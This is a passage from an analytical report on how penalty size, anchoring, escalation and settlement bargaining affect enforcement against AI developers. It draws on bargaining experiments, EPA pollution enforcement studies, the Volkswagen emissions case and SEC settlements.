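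Low assets also weaken the regulator's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a $2 billion claim, if the company has assets of $60 million and would spend $40 million of them on its defence, a court could collect at most the remaining $20 million. With a 50% chance of winning, the regulator expects $10 million from a trial that costs it $20 million, so it would do better financially by dropping the case. The company's lawyers can see this, but they can also see that a trial would use up most of the company's assets, which may make them willing to accept safety commitments that cost less than the defence.

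Shavell considered several remedies other than larger penalties: compulsory liability insurance, minimum assets for anyone who wants to engage in a risky activity, liability for parent companies and others who control the risky party, criminal liability, and direct safety regulation. All have drawbacks. Insurance makes a company more careful if the insurer can observe its precautions and charge accordingly, and less careful if the insurer cannot. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, added that asset requirements can shut out small companies whose activities would be worthwhile. The main penalties in the frontier-model laws apply only to large developers, most of which could probably pay a million-dollar penalty in full. Inability to pay is a more serious problem for smaller companies that face large consumer-law claims.

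### Officials who want an early announcement

The official who accepts a settlement does not keep the money, so an attorney general running for re-election may value a deal announced this autumn more than a larger one in two years. If an early announcement is worth the equivalent of $15 million to the office, the regulator's minimum in the main example falls from $30 million to $15 million. A company that knows the election calendar can time its offer accordingly.

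Officials who care about the headline figure may also accept a payment that costs the company less than it appears to. If a company discounts future payments at 8% a year, a $90 million settlement paid in ten equal annual instalments costs it about $60 million in today's money, but the regulator can still announce $90 million. Officials who want a courtroom victory or a precedent have less reason to settle, so the lowest settlement the regulator will accept rises.

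### Trading cash for conduct terms

In an all-cash settlement, every dollar the regulator gains is a dollar the company loses, but the two sides can value a conduct term differently. Suppose independent testing before each model release would cost the company $10 million and is worth $25 million to the regulator. Starting from the $60 million settlement, the company could instead offer the testing and $43 million in cash. Both sides would prefer this deal, because the company's total cost would fall to $53 million and the regulator would get a package it values at $68 million.

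The same swap would make sense whether the starting point were $40 million or $400 million. If the company can afford the term and the regulator values it at more than it costs the company, bargainers who understand each other's interests should include it at any level of exposure. Higher exposure would then raise only the cash payment.

Exposure does matter when the company's maximum is too low to cover the cost of the term, because the regulator cannot pay the company to adopt a safety measure. Take three possible terms:

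- Corrected public statements about safety cost the company $2 million, and the regulator values them at $10 million.
- Independent testing costs $10 million, and the regulator values it at $25 million.
- A slow, staged release of the next model costs $150 million in lost revenue, and the regulator values it at $300 million.

The results below are for a regulator that wants as many of these terms as it can get and then takes the rest of the company's maximum in cash.

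| Company's maximum | Terms it can accept | Most cash left over |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Corrected statements | $2 million |
| $90 million | Corrected statements, independent testing | $78 million |
| $190 million | All three | $28 million |
| $1 billion | All three | $838 million |

Between $12 million and $162 million, a larger threat gets the regulator more cash but no more safety. At $162 million, the regulator can get the staged release if it is prepared to give up almost all the cash. Above that, a larger threat again adds only cash. The staged release is the expensive term and requires a large threat, which is an argument for billion-dollar exposure when the regulator wants to change when or whether a developer releases a model. Small penalties can produce promises of accuracy and paperwork, but they are unlikely to produce a costly delay.

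A regulator may get less than the table suggests because it has to judge what a term is worth with less information than the company has. For example, a developer will gladly offer a testing programme it had already planned, which costs it nothing extra, in return for $17 million off the payment. The regulator then gives up $17 million for testing that would have happened anyway. Officials who want an impressive announcement are especially likely to make this mistake.

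The company may fear a court order as well as a penalty. If there is a 20% chance that a judge would impose the staged release, that adds $30 million to what the company would give up to avoid a trial. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI carries this kind of threat, regardless of the number of violations.

A higher theoretical maximum penalty does not get the regulator a better settlement if the judge's likely award does not rise with it, if the company's assets are already at stake, or if the company doubts that the regulator would go to trial.

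### Experiments on bargaining and caps

Researchers can't rerun a real enforcement case with a different maximum penalty, but they can vary the penalty in a laboratory negotiation. Landeo describes one of the best-known bargaining experiments, published in 1995 by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, which tested why people who have the same information fail to settle. Students of law and public policy read the file of a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They had 30 minutes to negotiate, in six rounds, and each failed round cost them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the award was the $30,560 that a real judge had chosen after reading the same file.

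Some students learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before they read the file, and others learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their role gave estimates of the judge's award that favoured their own side, took longer to settle, and failed to settle more often. Landeo reports that later studies found the same bias in experienced litigants, and that attempts to talk people out of it generally had little effect. The bias makes a large and disputable claim harder to settle, because each side has more room to read the uncertainty in its own favour.

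*Damage Caps and Settlement* (Babcock and Pogarsky, 1999) tested how a legal limit on awards affects settlement. MBA and public policy students on negotiation courses negotiated for course grades. Half the groups faced a cap below the value of the claim, and the rest had none. The capped groups settled more often, because the cap ruled out the high awards that plaintiffs would otherwise have hoped for.

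A cap far above the value of the claim had the reverse effect. Pogarsky and Babcock (2001), in *Damage Caps, Motivated Anchoring, and Bargaining Impasse*, gave 462 students the materials for a personal injury suit and told some of them that the law capped damages at $1 million. The cap should have been too high to matter, but plaintiffs who were told of it expected larger awards, defendants did not raise their estimates to match, and fewer pairs settled. Psychologists call this influence of an irrelevant number anchoring.

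The nominal exposure in a consumer-law case resembles the high cap because it is a legal maximum far above any likely award. The 2001 experiment suggests that such a number influences the side it favors and has little effect on the other. A regulator who comes to believe in a billion-dollar claim may therefore hold out for too much and end up at trial, without having drawn a better offer from the company. SB 53's $1 million maximum is closer to the low cap, so cases under it should settle easily and for small sums.

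Real cases give some support to the finding on low caps. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms* (Avraham, 2007) found, in a database of more than 100,000 medical malpractice settlements, that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced the number of payments each year. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps on punitive damages reduced the size of trial awards but not their frequency. Neither study shows what a very high cap does, because legislatures usually pass caps to lower awards.

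### Experiments on extreme demands

Anchoring can also change the expected judgment if a large claim influences the judge or jury. Chapman and Bornstein tested this in *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996). According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, 56 mock jurors read about a woman who said her birth control pill had caused her ovarian cancer and who was suing the health insurer that had prescribed it. The researchers varied only the sum she asked for. The average award was about $990 when she asked for $100, $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, $440,000 when she asked for $5 million, and $490,000 when she asked for $1 billion.

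The $1 billion demand was 200 times the $5 million demand but brought only 11% more. The groups were so small that the difference may well be due to chance.

Marti and Wissler found that a demand can even be too high. They had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering. The $15 million request produced the highest awards, and jurors reacted against the $25 million request as greedy, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*. This result supports trial lawyers' longstanding advice that they should be able to make a demand with a straight face.

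Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, tested both effects together. Their plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence suggested $50,000, ignored the demand or attacked it as outrageous. The researchers simulated juries by combining each person's answers with those of eleven others. The larger demand made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, but it raised damages enough that the average value of the case went up. None of the defence's replies did much to cancel the effect.

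*Time is Money*, an online experiment by the same research group with 732 people, suggests that the form of the number also matters. A large lump-sum demand raised awards, as in earlier studies, but an equally large demand expressed as an amount per day of suffering did not. In enforcement cases, the government can ask for "$2,500 per violation" or for a total. If the result carries over, a state that never gives a total gives up some of the influence its claim might have on a jury.

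Irrelevant numbers can also influence judges' awards. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 federal magistrate judges a serious injury case. Some of the judges first had to rule on a plainly meritless request to dismiss it because the damages were below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear that type of case. According to the figures that Buck (2008) quotes from the study, these judges awarded $882,000 on average, almost 30% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

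A legal maximum can raise awards in the same way. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found similar effects in later experiments with judges, and LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) reports that Canadian judges who were reminded of a $300,000 cap awarded about $100,000, twice as much as judges who were not. In Robbennolt and Studebaker's *Anchoring in the Courtroom* (1999), mock jurors awarded more punitive damages when the cap was higher. A later study, *The Effects Of Punitive Damage Limitations And Split-Recovery Statutes*, asked college students to decide the case of a plaintiff who had caught HIV from a company's blood supply. Students given a $5 million cap awarded more than students given no cap, while those given caps of $50,000 or $300,000 awarded less.

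These experiments suggest that nominal exposure can affect the settlement range, because a company that expects a large number to influence the judge should pay more to settle. The effect is modest. If stating the full $2 billion in the main example raised the likely award by 30%, from $100 million to $130 million, the range would move from $30–90 million to $45–105 million. Even the top of the new range would be almost 95% below nominal exposure.

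Judges can also recognise an extreme number and say so, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did in the Meta case, where she found the company's very low counterproposal no more persuasive than the states' figure. The researchers who studied judges report on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that an extreme counter-offer does not cancel an anchor, since people tend to fix on one of the two numbers. They consider reasonable reference points, such as sentencing guidelines, more promising. That is a reason for a regulator to base its claim on past awards and evidence of harm rather than on the theoretical maximum.

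### How far students and mock jurors resemble corporate lawyers

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the 1995 bargaining study, 10,000 experimental dollars were worth one real dollar, so the $100,000 claim was worth $10. Landeo notes that the evidence on whether bigger payments change behaviour is inconclusive. She also cites research in which undergraduates behaved much like other people, but only in abstract games without a legal story.

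Unlike the students, a company negotiating with an attorney general employs several law firms, can look up what similar cases settled for and has a board that will question the amount. The New Jersey car dealer in the previous section said it had based its expectations on earlier awards, which is the opposite of anchoring on the statutory maximum. Experience does not remove bias, as the studies of litigants and judges show, but it does give negotiators figures other than the maximum to consider.

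The regulator's lawyers are experts too, but they have usually announced the large theoretical penalty in public, which puts them under a pressure that no laboratory has reproduced. An attorney general who has told voters that a company could owe billions will find it embarrassing to accept $60 million, even if that is a good settlement. The bias in favour of one's own side seems likely to be at least as strong among these lawyers as it was in the classroom experiments.

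Most of the experiments above measure mock jury awards rather than settlements, and none gave the parties a safety commitment to trade. The prediction that companies will swap conduct terms for cash therefore rests on theory, not on these experiments.

### Fines that people treat as prices

Even a fine that a company is certain to pay can fail to change its behaviour. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the study only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four carried on as before. The fine ended without explanation at the start of week 17.

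| Period | Late arrivals per week, average of six centres with the fine | Average of four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled when the centres introduced the fine and did not fall when they ended it. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, and then stopped feeling guilty once they were paying. Or they may have learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Before it, they did not know what a centre would do if they were late too often, and it might have expelled their child.

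The information explanation applies more naturally to companies, which can respond to information without feeling guilt. A developer that does not know how a regulator will react to a missing safety test has to consider the possibility of a lawsuit, a public scandal and new legislation, but once it has seen a competitor settle the same violation for $1 million, it can estimate the penalty. The first small settlement with an AI company may therefore do some harm beyond that case by showing the rest of the industry how lenient the regulator is.

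Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study after the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes, including letting him telephone the centres' managers to check that it had taken place. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) again used ten centres, over 18 weeks, but recorded each family separately. Late arrivals rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose most among families who had often been late already. If companies behave similarly, a low fine would increase violations most among the worst offenders.

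Other tests have been less clear. In an online survey about the day-care situation, respondents said they would be late less often with a fine and would go back to their old habits once it ended. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task and let them break the agreement, which left a partner with extra work. Neither a low nor a proportionate payment to the partner changed average performance, but people who cared about others performed worse when they could pay their way out, and self-interested people performed better. When the payment went to the experimenter, so that nobody could regard it as compensation, the people who cared about others also performed better.

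A company under pressure from investors is probably closer to the self-interested group, so the usual prediction that fines deter would be more reliable for AI developers than for parents. The fine still has to be large enough. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a big enough charge would have stopped parents from being late.

Escalation might let a regulator use smaller fines, since a violation now would bring heavier penalties and closer inspection later. New York and Illinois use a simple version in their frontier-model laws, which set a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the idea in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on whether inspections had found them complying. Compliance responded to the incentives, but less sharply than the theory predicts.

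The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got a better result with late parents than Haifa had. It began fining them in January 2013 at its 32 after-school centres, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96, or almost 40%. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Officials had also consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. The town introduced all of this together and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which part worked.

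The design still avoids the two weaknesses of the Haifa fine, which was a flat sum and appeared to be the worst possible consequence. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a stipulated penalty that rises with each day of breach and with the company's revenue, and a court with the power to halt a model's release if the company pays but keeps breaching.

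## Evidence from environmental settlements

Environmental law offers the best statistical evidence on whether penalties change company behavior. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts inspect the same plants year after year, and large plants report their discharges every month. Researchers can therefore compare plants' behavior before and after a fine, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

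Discounts from nominal exposure are as steep in environmental settlements as in the Meta case. In August 2026 Old Dutch Mustard, a condiment maker in New Hampshire, settled allegations that it had broken the Clean Water Act on more than 1,700 days since 2019 by discharging acidic pollutants into a tributary of the Souhegan River. At the maximum penalty of $68,445 a day, its exposure was about $116 million. Clark (2026) reports in *Code Yellow* that the company agreed to pay $50,000 and to draw up a plan to keep pollutants out of the river. That is about $29 per day of violation, a discount of 99.96%. But four months earlier a criminal court had fined the company $1.5 million and sentenced its president to 18 months in prison, so the civil penalty was a small part of the total punishment.

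### How EPA arrives at a figure

The Clean Air Act requires EPA or a court to weigh several factors when setting a penalty, including the size of the business, its compliance history, how long the violation lasted, how serious it was and what the company gained from it (Broome, Knauss and Singh, 2021, *What Cos. Must Know About EPA Clean Air Act Penalty Math*). EPA turns these factors into dollar amounts through written penalty policies. The main one for factories and power plants is the *CAA Stationary Source Civil Penalty Policy*.

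EPA's lawyers calculate a settlement penalty by adding the economic benefit of the violation to an amount for its gravity, rather than by working down from the statutory maximum. The economic benefit is what the company saved by breaking the law, including costs it never paid and the use of money that it spent late. The gravity amount depends on how far the plant exceeded its limit, how toxic the pollutant was, how sensitive the surroundings were and how long the violation lasted. The lawyers then adjust the sum, which EPA calls the preliminary deterrence amount, for factors such as the company's cooperation, its past violations, its ability to pay and the risk that EPA would lose in court.

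This example follows those steps with invented figures and leaves out tax. A plant installs a $2 million filter two years late and avoids $100,000 a year in running costs during the delay. The company's discount rate is 8% a year.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Return on $2 million kept for two extra years | $333,000 |
| Running costs never paid | $200,000 |
| Gravity of the violation | $150,000 |
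| Preliminary deterrence amount | $683,000 |
| 20% off the gravity component for cooperation | −$30,000 |
| Reduction for the risk of losing in court | −$100,000 |
| Settlement figure | $553,000 |

The statutory maximum for the same violation is $90.8 million ($124,426 a day for 730 days). The settlement is 0.6% of that, but still slightly more than the $533,000 the plant gained.

The daily maximum serves only as a ceiling in this calculation, and the ceiling rarely matters unless the violation is flagrant and lasts only a few days. If Congress doubled the maximum, the settlement figure would stay at $553,000 unless EPA also raised its gravity amounts. EPA has sometimes raised them, as in 2013, when it adjusted its penalty policies for inflation. A company's lawyers can do the same calculation, so both sides begin bargaining from a figure much closer to the expected judgment than to the nominal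 exposure.

EPA includes the economic benefit of a violation in its penalties because penalties used to be too low. In the late 1970s its administrator, Douglas Costle, said that many of the 3,000 major industrial facilities then breaking emission limits expected penalties and legal bills to cost them less than the required equipment. But in 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that in nearly two-thirds of the penalty cases it examined from the previous fiscal year, it found no evidence that EPA had calculated or charged the economic benefit. The audit checked case files, so some of those penalties may have exceeded the benefit anyway. Still, it shows that a regulator can have a sound method for removing the profit from a violation and often fail to apply it.

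### What one fine did to a state's paper mills

The most useful study of fines for this question is Shimshack and Ward (2005), *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*. It uses monthly reports of two common water pollutants for 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills exceeded their permitted limits 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000.

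In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since other mills learn from the fine that the regulator is willing to punish them too. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year.

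The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. If that ratio holds for larger changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine, including administrative consent orders, had no detectable effect. The study included only 44 of these, so it could have missed a small effect, but the result gives regulators reason to be cautious about giving up the whole payment in exchange for promises.

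Mills reported their own discharges, so a tougher regulator might have led them to file more false reports rather than pollute less. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by checking whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. They could not fully rule out that fines came at times when regulators were also getting stricter in ways missing from the data. With only 24 fines, a few such cases could make the effect of fining look larger than it is.

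Studies like this must also account for the fact that regulators do not choose their targets at random. Shimshack and Ward cite a 1998 study by the economist Eric Helland, who found evidence that regulators inspect plants more often when those plants are more likely to violate. A simple comparison can therefore make enforcement appear to increase violations. In Shimshack and Ward's data, mills that had received a formal order seemed more likely to violate the following year, but the link disappeared once Shimshack and Ward accounted for each mill's general record.

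Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions than mills owned by smaller firms did. Most frontier AI developers are large firms, so a formal case may influence them more than a routine check would.

Stafford found in 2002 that hazardous waste violations fell after a rule change raised the maximum penalty. But as Shimshack and Ward point out, she had no data on the fines regulators actually imposed. Companies may have reacted to the higher maximum itself, or they may have expected actual fines to rise with it.

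### Escalation and the size of the fine

EPA also treats repeat offenders more harshly. It can designate a plant a high priority violator, which brings more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for fixing the problem. The plant keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation. One large Texas refinery received the designation in 2011 after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open and the pressure caused a leak. A minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, then brought twice the usual fine. The refinery lost the designation in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

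*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) measures the value of this escalation. The working-paper version, revised in 2019, has records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. The figures below are averages per plant per quarter.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a fine | Average fine, counting plants that paid none | Chance of investing in pollution control |
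|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

These averages cannot show that escalation works, since the worst polluters would attract larger fines under any system. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which each plant compares the cost of a pollution-control investment with the future inspections, fines and other burdens that it would avoid. They estimated those costs from the plants' actual choices and then simulated what the plants would do under different rules. Their main results, in the working-paper version, were:

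| Simulated rule | Plants that are high priority violators | Average fine per plant | Pollution damage per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Fines for high priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |
| No escalation, total fines unchanged | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| No escalation, fines high enough to keep pollution unchanged | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
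| Fines equal to the damage from the extra pollution | 1.7% | $54,760 | $1.31 million |

Doubling the top fines reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Removing escalation while collecting the same total in fines increased the damage by 164%, according to the published version, whose figures differ slightly from the table's. Very large fines did reduce pollution, but charging each violator the full damage from its extra pollution meant collecting about 180 times as much money for a 13% improvement.

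The simulation without escalation removes both the higher fines and the cost to a plant of being on the list, which Blundell and colleagues estimate is equivalent to a fine of $10,900 a quarter and which may come from bad publicity. The 164% therefore reflects the whole system of escalating pressure. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 30.1% figure has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. No regulator has tried the simulated rule.

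In the simpler version of the model, a typical pollution-control investment is as costly to a plant as $480,000 in fines. A high priority violator paying average fines would take 15 years to pay that much. Fines alone therefore don't explain well why plants invest. Getting off the list of high priority violators is another reason to invest.

Both studies suggest that regulators improve compliance more by showing that they will act, and will act more harshly next time, than by raising each fine. The studies did not measure what companies agree to in settlements. To apply the lesson about compliance to an AI developer, an attorney general would need to have a credible second step ready, such as a court order to delay a release, in case the developer breached its first settlement.

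### The Volkswagen settlement

Volkswagen's nominal exposure for its emissions fraud was in the billions. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal level, according to the EPA. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions during normal driving.

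Volkswagen's settlements covered about 555,000 US cars. The Clean Air Act then allowed a penalty of $37,500 for each car sold that did not match its certification, so the nominal exposure on that claim was about $20.8 billion. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen paid $1.5 billion to resolve the government's civil environmental, customs and financial claims. Even if that whole amount had been for the Clean Air Act claim, it would be only 7% of the exposure. The company also paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

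The duties cost much more than the civil penalty. Under the first settlement, in June 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion. About $10 billion was for buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners, $2.7 billion was for projects to reduce pollution and $2 billion was for electric vehicle charging and promotion. The consent decrees that the Justice Department secured were worth more than $20 billion in total, according to *The Volkswagen 'Dieselgate' Clean Air Act Settlement* (2020). The whole package cost about as much as the exposure on the main claim, although the civil penalty alone implies a discount of at least 93%.

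Fortune (2016) reported that Volkswagen had to repair or buy back 85% of the 475,000 smaller-engined cars by June 2019 or pay a stipulated penalty of $100 million for each percentage point it fell short.

| Cars repaired or bought back by June 2019 | Stipulated penalty |
|---|---|
| 85% or more | None |
| 84% | $100 million |
| 80% | $500 million |
| 70% | $1.5 billion |

One percentage point is 4,750 cars, so the penalty was about $21,000 for each car by which Volkswagen fell short. The $10 billion set aside for owners is also about $21,000 per car, so Volkswagen could not expect to save money by failing to reach owners. The penalty applied to an easily counted result, whereas EPA decrees more commonly charge by the day, at a rate that rises in steps the longer a breach continues.

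The third settlement, in 2017, required Volkswagen to hire an independent compliance auditor and to test its vehicles on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. The auditor, Larry Thompson, was a former US deputy attorney general who also served as the monitor in the criminal case. Road testing is the closest equivalent in this case to a safety commitment by an AI developer, because it changed how the company checked its products and made the cheating much harder to repeat.

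The case is weak evidence that nominal exposure produced these terms, because Volkswagen faced several other pressures at once. It had admitted to regulators in 2015 that it had installed the software, so it had little chance of winning at trial. Each car was plainly a separate violation, which left little room to dispute the count. Car owners and criminal prosecutors were also pursuing the company, and it could afford to pay. EPA could also keep a carmaker from selling a new model by withholding a certificate, a power that no American regulator has over AI developers.

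In 2025 the Japanese truck maker Hino agreed to a civil penalty of $525 million to settle claims that it had falsified emissions data for more than 105,000 engines. The penalty was about $5,000 per engine, compared with at most $2,700 per car for Volkswagen. Hino also agreed to recall some engines and spend an estimated $300 million to offset the extra pollution, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026).

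### Enforcement since 2025

The likelihood of an EPA lawsuit fell after the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, although EPA's maximum penalties did not. In the year after the inauguration, the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits for EPA against alleged polluters, compared with 67 in the first year of the Biden administration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026). Courts entered 40 settlements, down from 112, and earlier administrations had started 33 of those 40 cases. The Environmental Integrity Project is an advocacy group, but it counted suits and settlements from court records.

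EPA describes the same period as a success. It concluded 2,127 civil cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the most in nine years, and assessed more than $652 million in civil penalties. Hino's penalty was about 80% of that amount. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office under President Obama, calculated that the Biden administration was responsible for 93% of the year's civil penalties and court-ordered or agreed corrective work, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. The number of cases EPA settled without going to court rose, but only half carried a penalty, compared with 59% in the same months of the Biden administration.

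EPA has also made it harder for its staff to obtain conduct terms. Since December 2025, staff have needed advance approval from the head of enforcement, a political appointee, for most requirements that a company monitor its pollution or pay for an outside audit. A March 2025 memo requires the same approval for any action that would "unduly burden" energy production. EPA can still win large settlements. Water Online's *EPA Obtains Over $450 Million In Penalties And Relief* reports a June 2026 settlement with the chemical maker Chemours worth more than $450 million in penalties and relief.

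Even a court-approved settlement may depend on who is in office. According to the advocacy group Earthjustice, the Justice Department has declared that an executive order can "displace" requirements in a 2020 consent decree. If the government stops asking a court to enforce a decree, the stipulated penalties may never come due.

These changes could test Shimshack and Ward's finding that credible enforcement matters more than the size of the penalty. The maximum penalties are the same but the threat of a lawsuit is weaker, so a rise in violations over the next few years would support the finding. The evidence so far is about what regulators do. In January 2026, EPA listed 3,001 facilities that had been in significant breach of the Clean Water Act for at least three years, and only 2% of them had faced any federal or state enforcement action in the past year.

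### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference between environmental and AI enforcement is that regulators can meter emissions. A paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit, and the mill measures its discharge and reports it every month. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of how safe an AI model is, so a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether a violation had happened. The studies of fines depend on those monthly reports, and researchers would have no comparable data for repeating the studies on AI.

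Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that even a standard enforced by measurement can fail if the company knows how the test works. A developer could likewise train a model to do well on a known safety test without making it safer in use. Regulators responded to the fraud by measuring emissions on the road, and the equivalent for AI would be to examine how a system behaves after release.

EPA's calculation of economic benefit would also be harder to apply to AI developers. EPA can use the price of a filter to work out what a plant saved by installing it late. An AI developer that skips a safety test may save $1 million on the test and gain $100 million by releasing its model a month before a competitor. A penalty based only on the cost of the test would leave the developer with nearly all the profit, while one based on the revenue would require an estimate that the developer could dispute for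 years.

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 mills under 23 regulatory authorities, while the frontier-model laws apply to only a handful of developers. A fine against one developer might influence the others even more strongly, since they watch one another closely. But EPA's escalation depends on inspecting plants often enough to catch a second violation, and state regulators do not routinely inspect AI developers.

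Escalating penalties also allow light punishment for a first offence. That is reasonable for small leaks, which made up most of the pollution in these studies. It is a poor fit for an AI accident that could kill dozens of people the first time, when there may be no earlier minor violation to trigger heavier penalties.

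## Evidence from securities settlements

The environmental studies measured whether plants broke the law again, but not whether companies kept their settlement promises. Evidence on such promises comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices stock markets and the sale of investments. The SEC settles most of its cases, and many of its settlements include a promise not to break the same law again. Journalists and academics have compared these promises with what the firms did next.

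### What the SEC can demand

Federal securities law has three tiers of maximum penalty, each charged per violation. The SEC set these amounts in January 2025:

| Tier | What the SEC has to prove | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation | $11,823 | $118,225 |
| Second | Fraud, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule | $118,225 | $591,127 |
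| Third | Second-tier conduct that also caused, or risked, substantial losses to others | $236,451 | $1,182,251 |

In court, the SEC can instead seek a penalty equal to everything the defendant gained from the violation, if that is more. A company that made $50 million from one reckless misstatement could owe $50 million rather than $591,127. The maximum penalty therefore depends less on the number of violations than it does under consumer law, because a large gain produces a large maximum even for a single violation.

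Besides the penalty, the main remedy the SEC can seek is disgorgement, which makes defendants give up their illegal gains. The SEC can also bar people from the securities industry or from running public companies. According to Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, in cases against firms it usually requires an independent consultant to oversee compliance and sometimes requires the firm to dismiss employees. She adds that defendants often fight an injunction harder than a fine, because an injunction can lead to an industry ban and automatically disqualify a firm from other business.

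The SEC can waive the disqualifications, and it has often done so for large banks. CJR's *NYT With More on the SEC's Soft Touch With Big Banks* (2012) cites a New York Times analysis that found about 350 waivers in ten years. JPMorgan Chase had settled six fraud cases in 13 years and obtained at least 22 waivers, partly by citing "a strong record of compliance with securities laws". Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), which drew on an analysis with Velikonja, criticized the same leniency toward large firms. By granting waivers routinely, the SEC gave up a threat that worried these firms more than the penalties did.

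### Firms that broke their promises

*In SEC Fraud Cases, Banks Make and Break Promises*, a 2011 New York Times article by Edward Wyatt, identified at least 51 cases over 15 years in which the SEC concluded that a Wall Street firm had broken an anti-fraud law after agreeing not to. The cases involved 19 firms. Bank of America's securities unit had promised four times since 2005 not to violate one major anti-fraud statute. Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Weil found that one Citigroup subsidiary had settled five times in eight years under the same law, according to CJR's *NYT and Bloomberg show how often banks violate promises* (2011).

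These counts show that the promises did not prevent repeat violations, but they don't measure how often the promises failed. Wyatt's figure has no denominator, and two firms disputed it. Anti-fraud statutes also cover almost any misleading statement to investors, so a bank that misled bond buyers in 2005 and fund investors in 2010 would have broken the same promise through unrelated conduct.

US authorities had prosecuted 240 companies for foreign bribery by 2021, and 13 of them, about 5%, were repeat offenders, according to Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021). The Justice Department said in 2022 that 10% to 20% of its corporate criminal settlements involved a company with an earlier one, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism*. The second figure is higher partly because it is a share of cases rather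 than companies and also counts earlier offences other than bribery.

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. These relatively small fines may have failed to deter the big companies. But a bank with 200,000 employees also has many more chances to break the law than one with 2,000, and would probably have more repeat violations even if the fines were proportionate.

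Lund and Sarin also found steep increases in banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips in the decade after the financial crisis, when fines on companies were growing. These increases are weaker evidence that misconduct rose, because the federal systems for consumer complaints and whistleblower tips were new in 2011 and their use would have grown anyway as people learned about them.

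### What a promise to obey the law adds

A company has to obey the law whether or not it promises to in a settlement, so the promise matters only if it increases the consequences of a second violation. If a court has entered the promise as an injunction, the SEC can ask the court to hold the company in contempt. If the SEC has put it in an administrative order, each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate offence, which raises the maximum penalty.

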